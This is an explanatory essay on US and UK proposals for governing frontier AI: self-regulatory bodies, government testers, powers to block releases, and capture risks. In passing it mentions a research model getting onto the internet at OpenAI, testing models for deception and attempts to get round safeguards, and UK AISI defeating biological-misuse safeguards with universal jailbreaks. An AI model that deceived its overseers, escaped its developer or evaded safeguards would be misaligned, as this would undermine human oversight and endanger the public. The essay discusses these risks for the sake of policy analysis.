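The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) regulates more than 3,000 American brokerage firms, and a firm must belong to it to trade securities for customers. FINRA monitors and investigates its members, and can fine them, suspend them, or permanently bar them, which can take away a firm's whole business. A member can appeal within FINRA, then to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and finally to a federal court.

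The SEC, a government agency, supervises FINRA and approves its rules. A minor rule change takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse it. A major one needs public comment and SEC approval first, which often takes a few months. Legislatures are usually much slower. FINRA also funds itself through industry fees, so it can hire without waiting for money from Congress.

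FINRA's record on enforcement is mixed. Tech Trenches' *We Pay You to Slow Us Down* cites Andrew Tuch, a law professor who read every FINRA disciplinary case from 2008 to 2013 and found that it had sanctioned only eighteen investment bankers, none for advising on a public merger or a registered share offering. Tuch called the self-regulation of investment bankers a failure. The absence of such cases over six years is at least a reason to ask how hard FINRA looked for violations, though bankers may rarely have broken the rules in that work.

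### The 2026 proposals

Thomas wants Congress to create a self-regulatory organization for AI, modeled on FINRA. The law would require every developer above certain levels of computing power, revenue or research spending to join. He would build the organization out of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that, as of April 2026, included every major American frontier developer except xAI. A new federal agency would have the final say over the organization's rules and penalties, partly because the Constitution limits Congress's power to give public authority to a private body.

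In Thomas's main example, a model scores above a set level on a test of biological risk. Its developer must then run further safety tests and submit the results. If the results are inadequate, the developer must reduce the danger or keep the model off the market. If it releases the model anyway, the SRO can suspend the model and fine the company. The agency can sue if the SRO fails to act.

In July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, made a similar proposal in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He wants a Standards Body to decide which models count as "Frontier-class" and test them for deception, attempts to get round safeguards, and dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. The body would update its tests perhaps every three months, and could coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger became serious enough.

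| | FINRA | Thomas | Hassabis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board | Majority independent of the industry | One seat for each member company, plus independent directors | Includes independent technical experts and open-source representatives |
| Money | Industry fees | Developers' fees | Mostly industry |
| Author of the rules or tests | FINRA, with SEC approval | Committees that may include developers' staff, with agency approval | The body itself, at first in consultation with developers |
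| Membership or review | Compulsory | Compulsory | Voluntary at first, later a condition of release in the US |
| Time for testing before release | None | A minimum period, length not specified | Up to 30 days |

Neither plan is complete. Mark Thomas himself wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that many details of governance are still unspecified. Hassabis doesn't say how many independent experts would sit on his board or who would appoint them.

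The 30 days match the length of the voluntary review in Trump's executive order of June 2026. An earlier draft of that order proposed 90 days, and the administration shortened the period after the industry objected, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. A month may be enough to repeat a developer's tests of biological knowledge, but it looks short for testing alignment, given that Apollo's team has four months at OpenAI.

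Sam Altman and Satya Nadella were among the rivals who praised Hassabis's idea, Peers reported in *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support*. Hassabis told Axios he hoped the body would be working before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Within days, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. The accord that followed in September did not create such a body. Amodei wanted a stricter body, a federal agency that could from its first day block a release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

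### Antitrust law

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict competition. If five developers agreed to hold back their next models for two months, customers would have fewer products to choose from, and a court might treat the agreement much like a cartel. The developers' good intentions may not help them, because in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work.

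The law firm Crowell & Moring reports that plaintiffs have filed antitrust suits over AI companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development, and warns that the regular meetings under the White House accord may raise the same concern. The suits may fail, but a cautious lawyer would probably still let a company share a method for finding jailbreaks and stop it from discussing release dates with competitors, even though cooperation on release dates would do the most to slow a race.

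An SRO avoids this problem because Congress authorises its members to cooperate. FINRA's members can agree on standards of conduct without breaking antitrust law, and Thomas expects an AI body to have the same protection.

Protected meetings can also hide ordinary collusion. A 1994 scandal revealed that share dealers had been avoiding prices that ended in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between their buying and selling prices wide at investors' expense. The industry's self-regulator had failed to stop them, so the SEC required it to reserve board seats for the public. A law for AI could protect agreements on testing and delays while leaving agreements on prices and customers illegal. An agency would still have to distinguish delays for safety from those that mainly protected the slowest member's sales.

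### A dozen members

FINRA's member firms paid it $958.8 million in regulatory fees in 2024, according to Tech Trenches. That averages less than $320,000 a firm, and FINRA can expel almost any of them without much effect on the market. Thomas expects an AI body to have perhaps a dozen members. If they split a $300 million budget equally, each would pay $25 million and expect the body to respond to its concerns.

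Punishing a member would also be harder. When FINRA bars a broker, the customers find another one, but a frontier developer may supply software to hospitals, banks and the government. When the government suspended Fable 5, some of its own senior officials pressed for a way to restore access. An SRO would face the same pressure with far less political power to resist it.

Thomas sees some advantages in having few companies to regulate. The SEC struggles to follow every rule change in finance, and Bernie Madoff was able to run an enormous fraud among thousands of other dealers. An agency overseeing a dozen companies could know each of them well.

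If each of a dozen companies had a seat on the board, an independent majority would require at least 13 more directors. All of them should understand frontier AI and have no financial stake in it, and such people are rare. Directors' interests can also change after they join, which Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy call "composition drift" in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. For example, a professor who starts consulting for a developer may still count as a representative of the public.

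### Who pays and who writes the test

Tech Trenches objects that under Hassabis's plan developers would pay for the body and help design its first tests. These are the usual routes to regulatory capture, in which a regulator drifts toward serving the industry it oversees. A company that knows what is on a test can train its model to pass. Hassabis recognises this and wants the body to write its own secret tests "eventually", but he sets no date. Until then, a good score would be weaker evidence that a model is safe.

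Tech Trenches proposes funding the body with public money, having secret tests ready on the first day, and hiring engineers away from the developers to write them. This would remove the conflict of interest, but it depends on the government paying salaries it has so far refused to pay.

Nguyen and colleagues propose a compromise in which the industry would pay for shared testing equipment but not for deciding what "safe" means. Public-interest institutions would carry out the evaluations, and each developer would commit both money and access to its models for several years, so that it couldn't quietly withdraw either after a bad report. This seems the better plan, because computing power is probably the most expensive part of testing, and a company gains little influence by paying for a machine that every evaluator uses. A government or foundation could afford to fund the committee that writes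 the definitions.

Capture can also hurt companies outside the industry body. Thomas thinks this danger is small in AI, because frontier models already cost billions of dollars and the cost of compliance wouldn't keep anyone out. Tech Trenches replies that costs fall quickly, citing an estimate that pretraining efficiency roughly triples every year. At that rate, a capability level that costs $1 billion to reach today would cost about $37 million in three years, and a fixed threshold would then cover start-ups.

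Hassabis's answer is to keep raising the threshold. That protects start-ups, but it makes sense only if the level of capability at which models become dangerous rises too. A model that can help somebody make a pathogen is no less dangerous because better models exist, unless defences have improved. The body would have to choose between burdening small companies and exempting models that it once considered too dangerous to release untested. Its largest members would benefit from burdening small companies, which is a good reason for an outside agency to make the decision.

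### A developer that refuses to join

During the voluntary stage of Hassabis's proposal, a developer that skipped the review could release its model up to a month before a rival that took part. The rival might then skip the next review. A large company may stay out of an industry body even when most of its competitors have joined, as xAI has with the Frontier Model Forum. Hassabis would make the review compulsory once it had proved effective, but proving this could take a long time if the least careful developers never submitted a model.

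Requiring developers to pass the review before selling their models in the United States solves much of this, because a developer that refused would lose an enormous market. Foreign developers are harder to reach. Hassabis would apply the rule to models from any country, but if a Chinese company publishes a model's weights, anyone can download and keep them. An American body could stop companies from formally offering the model in the United States, as Tech Trenches points out, but it couldn't recall the copies, and its own members would still have to compete with them. Foreign governments might be slow to help. Nguyen and colleagues expect allies to distrust a body that American companies pay for, and suggest reserving seats for allied governments.

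A rule about releases also misses models that a company keeps for itself. The model that got onto the internet at OpenAI in September was a research model, and a review 30 days before release would have come too late to prevent that. Nguyen and colleagues therefore want evaluators to have access to internal systems as well. The body would then hold secrets from every leading developer, which would make it a prime target for spies.

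Forcing a company to join doesn't change how dangerous it thinks AI is. Under Thomas's plan, a developer that thought the risks were small would have a seat on the board and could lend its engineers to the committees that write the audit rules. It could argue for easier tests in good faith and with real expertise. The agency could overrule the committee, but only if someone on its staff knew enough to see that the tests were too easy.

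## Government testers and the power to stop a release

UK AISI, which has tested frontier models for the British government since 2023, already employs people who could probably tell when a test is too easy. No government spends more on such a body. But UK AISI can't stop a release, because no law gives it that power. The American proposals of 2026 would give an official that power, though they differ on how much expertise the official would need.

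### Britain's testers

A Bloomberg Opinion column in Mint puts UK AISI's annual budget at about £66 million. The institute has more than 100 technical staff, who came from universities, AI safety organisations, and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Many took a pay cut to join.

A government doesn't have to match the companies' salaries, because it needs only about a hundred of the thousands of people with the right skills to accept less money for work they think is important.

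A government tester can also learn things that no single developer knows. OpenAI can't examine Anthropic's unreleased models or attack its safeguards, but UK AISI may see both companies' work. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the institute reported finding universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. Its experts also compared the biological misuse safeguards on two models released six months apart, and needed about ten minutes to defeat the first model's and more than seven hours to defeat the second's. Comparisons like this could help lawmakers set a standard that developers can meet, such as safeguards that withstand a day of expert attack.

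UK AISI sees unreleased models only if companies let it. Anthropic gave it early access to Mythos, but a developer could provide a model only a few days before release, too late for a long test, or not provide it at all. The institute's staff are also bound by strict non-disclosure agreements, so the public doesn't learn everything they know. A Mint columnist writes that they voice concerns about new systems in private, and that many want governments to intervene more.

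Parliament could make access compulsory, but the leading developers are American. If a developer disliked the British tests, it could release its model everywhere else first. A cyberattack using the model could still reach British hospitals.

### Testing and regulating

A Mint columnist wants the British government to give UK AISI enforcement powers, and asks what the point is of monitoring a dangerous technology "if you can't stop it from being built". When testers and decision-makers are in different offices, the decision-makers can ignore the testers, as happened in Washington in June.

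There are also reasons to keep testing separate from enforcement. An engineer who suspects that a safeguard is broken might ask a friendly tester for help. If the tester could also fine the company, the company's lawyers would want to approve the question first. And an agency that has approved a model has a reason not to look too hard for faults in it later.

In American aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves aircraft, and a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates crashes but can only make recommendations. The board can criticise the FAA's approvals because it didn't make them. A similar split for AI would have testers publish their findings and require a separate regulator to answer in writing by a deadline. The regulator would then find it harder to ignore the findings, though it would still need a few experts of its own to understand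 them.

Compulsory access would partly make up for the lost candour, since a company would have to hand over its records even if it didn't trust the tester. But officials can only demand records they know about, so they would still depend on engineers to tell them about some problems.

### Who could block a model

OpenAI's June 2026 plan for federal regulation would make developers submit new models to the US government's testing centre before release. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that the centre couldn't block a model, and that a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. The requirement's effectiveness would therefore depend on the centre having enough staff to test models on time. Suppose five developers each release six models a year, and the centre has one team that needs three weeks to test a model. The team could test about 17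 of the 30 models, and the developers could release the other 13 untested.

Amodei took a stricter position in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so detailed rules might have been burdensome and still missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported laws that only required disclosure. He thinks the abilities of Mythos have since made some risks clear enough to justify binding rules. He compares frontier models to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, and wants regulation modelled on agencies like the FAA, with the power to block or reverse a release.

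Anthropic (2026) gave the details in its *Advanced AI Framework*, published with the essay:

1. The rules would cover a developer that trains models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, if it also earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development.
2. The developer would test its models for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. It would publish a report on these risks at least every six months.
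3. An independent evaluator would see the unredacted report, question the company, examine its most capable models and publish a review.
4. A government agency could act if the company hadn't published the required documents, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access, or if the developer or evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophe even with safeguards in place.
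5. The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models or, in extreme cases, restrictions on a model already in use.

Anthropic also offers lawmakers several ways to limit the agency. One is to require the agency to go to court for each penalty, with temporary measures allowed in an emergency. Another is to bar it from acting on its own assessment of the risk.

This second limit would leave the final decision to the evaluator. Suppose government testers find that a model can help someone make a pathogen, but the company and its evaluator both consider the risk low. The agency could block the model only by showing that the evaluator was unqualified or hadn't had enough time or access. Otherwise, the model would stay on the market. The rule protects companies from arbitrary officials, but a country with testers as good as Britain's would waste much of their knowledge.

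*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues instead that government should keep the final authority to set and enforce standards. ARI would also have government do the testing at first, because a market of private evaluators will take time to develop. Anthropic accepts that a government evaluator might eventually replace the private ones, so it and ARI disagree less about who should test than about whether officials may act on the results.

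Anthropic's framework is also looser than the comparison with aviation suggests. Airlines can't carry passengers on a new type of aeroplane until it has passed review. The framework would have companies engage an evaluator "regularly", but it doesn't expressly require a passing grade before each release.

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce act sooner. According to a summary by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the Secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". A licensed verifier that found such a risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Ignoring an order could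 cost up to $10 million a day.

This power suits an emergency, such as an agent breaking into other companies' computers, better than it suits alignment. If testers thought a model had a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe within the next two years, the danger would be serious, but a court might not call it imminent.

A separate bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down models it considers too dangerous, according to the Office of Representative Lieu's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Companies would have to keep the technical means to do so. The penalty for disobeying an emergency order would be up to $20 million a day, according to the same office's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*.

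The federal government has already stopped a release without any of these laws. President Trump's executive order of early June forbade agencies to impose licensing or preclearance on AI products (Defense One, 2026). Ten days later, the Commerce Department used its export powers to require a licence for Fable 5. The White House has since written a process for reviewing models before release. It outlined the process to a few companies but hadn't published it before the November election, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, and a nonprofit has sued to obtain it. Congress is therefore mainly choosing what rules the government must follow when it blocks a model.

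### Rules that Anthropic can afford

Anthropic would benefit from some of the rules it proposes. If compliance costs a developer $50 million a year, that is 10% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but only 0.1% for one that earns $50 billion. Khan similarly argues that the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's plan would impose a cost on a start-up just as it reached the frontier.

Both companies may also have financial reasons to want a slower race. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggest that the real reason for the companies' interest in a slowdown could be how fast they are spending money. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* notes that Anthropic was preparing its share offering when it published the framework. A responsible image and predictable rules could both appeal to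 investors.

But parts of the framework would be bad for Anthropic. Under it, complying with federal rules wouldn't protect a company from lawsuits, fines would rise with worldwide revenue, and Congress wouldn't override state laws unless the federal ones were at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. Its computing threshold is a tenth of California's. A company that wanted only to burden its rivals would probably have left these provisions out.

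Lawmakers don't have to determine Anthropic's motives. They can keep the clauses that would restrain the company and look most closely at those that would restrain the agency, such as the one barring it from acting on its own assessment. They could also reduce costs for start-ups by having the government pay for the tests.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA is an awkward model because it approved the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017. One of the planes crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. On both flights, a faulty sensor reading triggered flight-control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down.

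The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing, as American law allows. About 1,500 Boeing employees did the work on the FAA's behalf while Boeing paid their salaries. The FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 staff.

Official inquiries found that the FAA hadn't understood what it was approving. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, reported in October 2019 that the agency knew too little about how MCAS worked. In 2020 the Transportation Department's inspector general found that key FAA certification engineers didn't know Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development, though the agency's flight-test staff did.

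The House Transportation Committee blamed both Boeing and the FAA in its final report that September. Boeing had assumed that pilots would react to an MCAS fault within about four seconds. One of its test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator and called the result catastrophic, but Boeing didn't tell the FAA. The committee also described "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA, whose managers had sometimes sided with Boeing against the agency's own experts.

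A regulator can delegate safely only if it keeps enough skill to decide what to delegate. The FAA treated MCAS as a minor feature, and by the time it had become a critical one, no certification engineer at the agency was looking at the whole system. The regulator must also be able to redo some of the analysis, because the assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds looked reasonable until somebody tested it. In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the company employees who act on its behalf, and barred the agency from delegating the review of certain critical features until it had checked the assumptions about how people would respond.

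A government might let an AI developer run routine tests of a model's biological knowledge, then repeat a sample of them itself. It would need its own staff to notice when a change, such as turning a chatbot into an agent, makes an old result worthless.

Alignment is harder to delegate than aircraft safety. Engineers knew long before 2017 that a critical system shouldn't depend on one sensor, so a competent outsider who had seen the design could have objected. Alignment testers have few such rules. A government that delegates alignment tests therefore needs people who can judge unfamiliar methods, and it would have fewer of them than the FAA has aviation engineers.

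The FAA could also ground the 737 MAX, and did for 20 months. A government can have a developer switch off a model running on the developer's own servers, but nobody can recall weights that a thief has copied. Checking a model before release, and protecting it from theft before that, therefore matter even more for AI than for aircraft.

### What governments want

Skilled testers with legal powers would still work for politicians, who may care little about distant risks. Suppose a delay costs the country $20 billion this year and lowers the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by half a percentage point, spread evenly over the next 20 years. The delay prevents $50 billion of expected harm, which is more than it costs. A president who thinks only about a four-year term would count a fifth of that benefit, or $10 billion, and reject the delay.

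Trump has called fears about AI a hoax, according to Mint, and MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* quotes him as saying he is "100% in favor of Super Intelligence". A testing centre that answered to him would have trouble getting him to act on a warning, however good its evidence.

A specialised agency has different incentives from a president. People blame a drug regulator when it approves a drug that kills patients, but rarely when patients die waiting for a good drug, so the regulator tends toward caution. A legislature can use this tendency by making safety an agency's only job. Until 1996, the FAA had a duty to promote aviation as well as keep it safe. Congress removed the duty to promote aviation after a fatal crash in Florida. The American testing centre's latest name includes "Advancing Innovation", which suggests its mission is still mixed.

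Voters can also change politicians' incentives. In a September poll reported in WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. But public pressure tends to follow visible events. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation did more than anything else to build support in Congress. If the first visible event is a catastrophe, the pressure will come too late to prevent it. This problem has no complete solution, but a law passed while voters are worried can require officials to keep testing after the worry fades.

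Another worry is that a government with the power to license AI can choose who may have it. It could block a critic's model and approve a supporter's, or keep for itself abilities that it denies to everyone else. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity. Amodei himself warns that powerful AI could help a government stay in power permanently.

Written reasons, expiry dates and appeals to a court make favouritism harder. Anthropic would also require the agency to hold models with equal capabilities to the same standard. But if the Secretary has to justify an order and the evidence is uncertain, a dangerous model may go back on sale. Making the developer prove safety instead would stop more dangerous models, but it would also give officials more opportunity to punish companies they dislike.

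This danger exists even without a licensing law, as the suspension of Fable 5 showed. A statute that made officials publish a standard and their evidence would have left them less room for favouritism.

Politicians may also put pressure on the testers. House Science Committee (2026) reproduces a bill that would require the American centre's director to have suitable experience. That requirement wouldn't have helped Burns, who had the experience but lasted only four days. A legal duty to publish a summary of every test by a fixed date would be more useful, because officials would have to break the law to suppress a bad result. Tests by a second country would help too. If the American government suppressed a finding, the British government might publish it, provided the developer had let both test the model.

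### Testers who come from the companies

UK AISI recruits from the companies it tests. A former OpenAI employee knows where the company's tests are weak, but may also have friends there or own its shares. Testers who took a pay cut have a financial reason to return to industry, and a harsh report could make that harder.

The columnist's account suggests that the staff are, if anything, more worried than their former employers. People who accept less money to test for danger probably think there is some. That bias could lead them to read too much into an ambiguous result, which is a reason to publish their methods. Capture usually means the opposite bias, in favor of the companies being tested.

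A government can require testers to sell their shares, keep them off their former employer's models for a year or two, and make them wait before returning to an AI company. Each rule makes the job less attractive, so the government may have to compensate testers. Suppose UK AISI's 100 technical staff earn £150,000 each and a quarter of them leave every year. Paying those who leave a full year's salary to stay away from the companies would cost £3.75 million a year, or less than 6% of the budget, which seems worth it.

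Capture can also happen without anyone changing jobs. Under OpenAI's plan, the testing centre would develop its methods with the companies it measures. Khan warns that a body that keeps updating its own standards is always open to influence from whoever knows the most. Khan proposes the ordinary procedure for binding American rules, in which an agency publishes a draft, takes comments from everyone and gives reasons for each change. This is slower, but a company would have to argue for an easier test in public.

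### How many testers

A draft bill from June 2026 would have given the American centre $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). If a technical employee costs $400,000 a year including overheads, and half the budget goes on staff, $100 million would pay for 125 people, or 25 for each of five developers. The $20 million in the House bill would pay for five per developer, fewer than the six people Apollo has at OpenAI to examine one set of questions.

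Khan thinks that because there are so few frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a market of private auditors. The government also has classified intelligence and weapons experts that private auditors lack. But testers can draw on this knowledge only if they have security clearances and agencies agree to share it, and Khan says usable arrangements for this don't yet exist.

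Lawmakers could also give testers more work by changing which models a law covers. A Senate bill published by the Office of Senator Warner (2026), which would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board, defines a frontier model by whether it performs well at tasks that seriously threaten security or public safety. This definition would cover a dangerous model trained with little computing power, which a computing threshold would miss. But somebody has to test a model to find out whether the law applies to it, so the definition depends on the government having testers.

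### The new Congress

From January 2027 Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need the support of at least four Republicans. Wiblin thinks this is possible for an AI bill, because several Republican senators already want to act. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 senators, 11 more than the Democrats will have, and 290 representatives, about 31 more than they will have.

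Trump opposes binding rules, so a strong law on blocking releases would probably need either his signature or many Republicans to break with him. Democrats also disagree about what such a law should contain. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* reports that Senator Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants enforceable federal standards and independent audits before release. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders would create a federal AI department, suspend advanced AI development until the department had written safety rules, and ban superintelligence permanently. Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only weaker state laws, and may go ahead without Obernolte, her Republican co-author.

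Smaller measures have better prospects. Wiblin expects broad support for making companies protect their model weights from Chinese theft, and perhaps for compulsory incident reports, whistleblower protection and kill switches. Congress could put money for the testing centre into a defence or spending bill that the president can't easily veto, and it can use hearings to obtain facts without passing a law. House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours.

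Funding for testers is therefore more likely to pass than a power to act on what they find. Funding alone would leave the United States about where Britain is now, with officials who can recognise a dangerous model but can only ask its developer not to release it.

Another serious incident could change legislators' votes within days. Wiblin expects the legislators who then join the debate to know much less about AI than those who work on it now, and the public to be much angrier. Congress might pass whatever bill was ready, so he wants people to draft good ones beforehand. A frightened Congress would have little time for the details that need the most thought, such as whether an agency may act on its own tests and who has to prove what.
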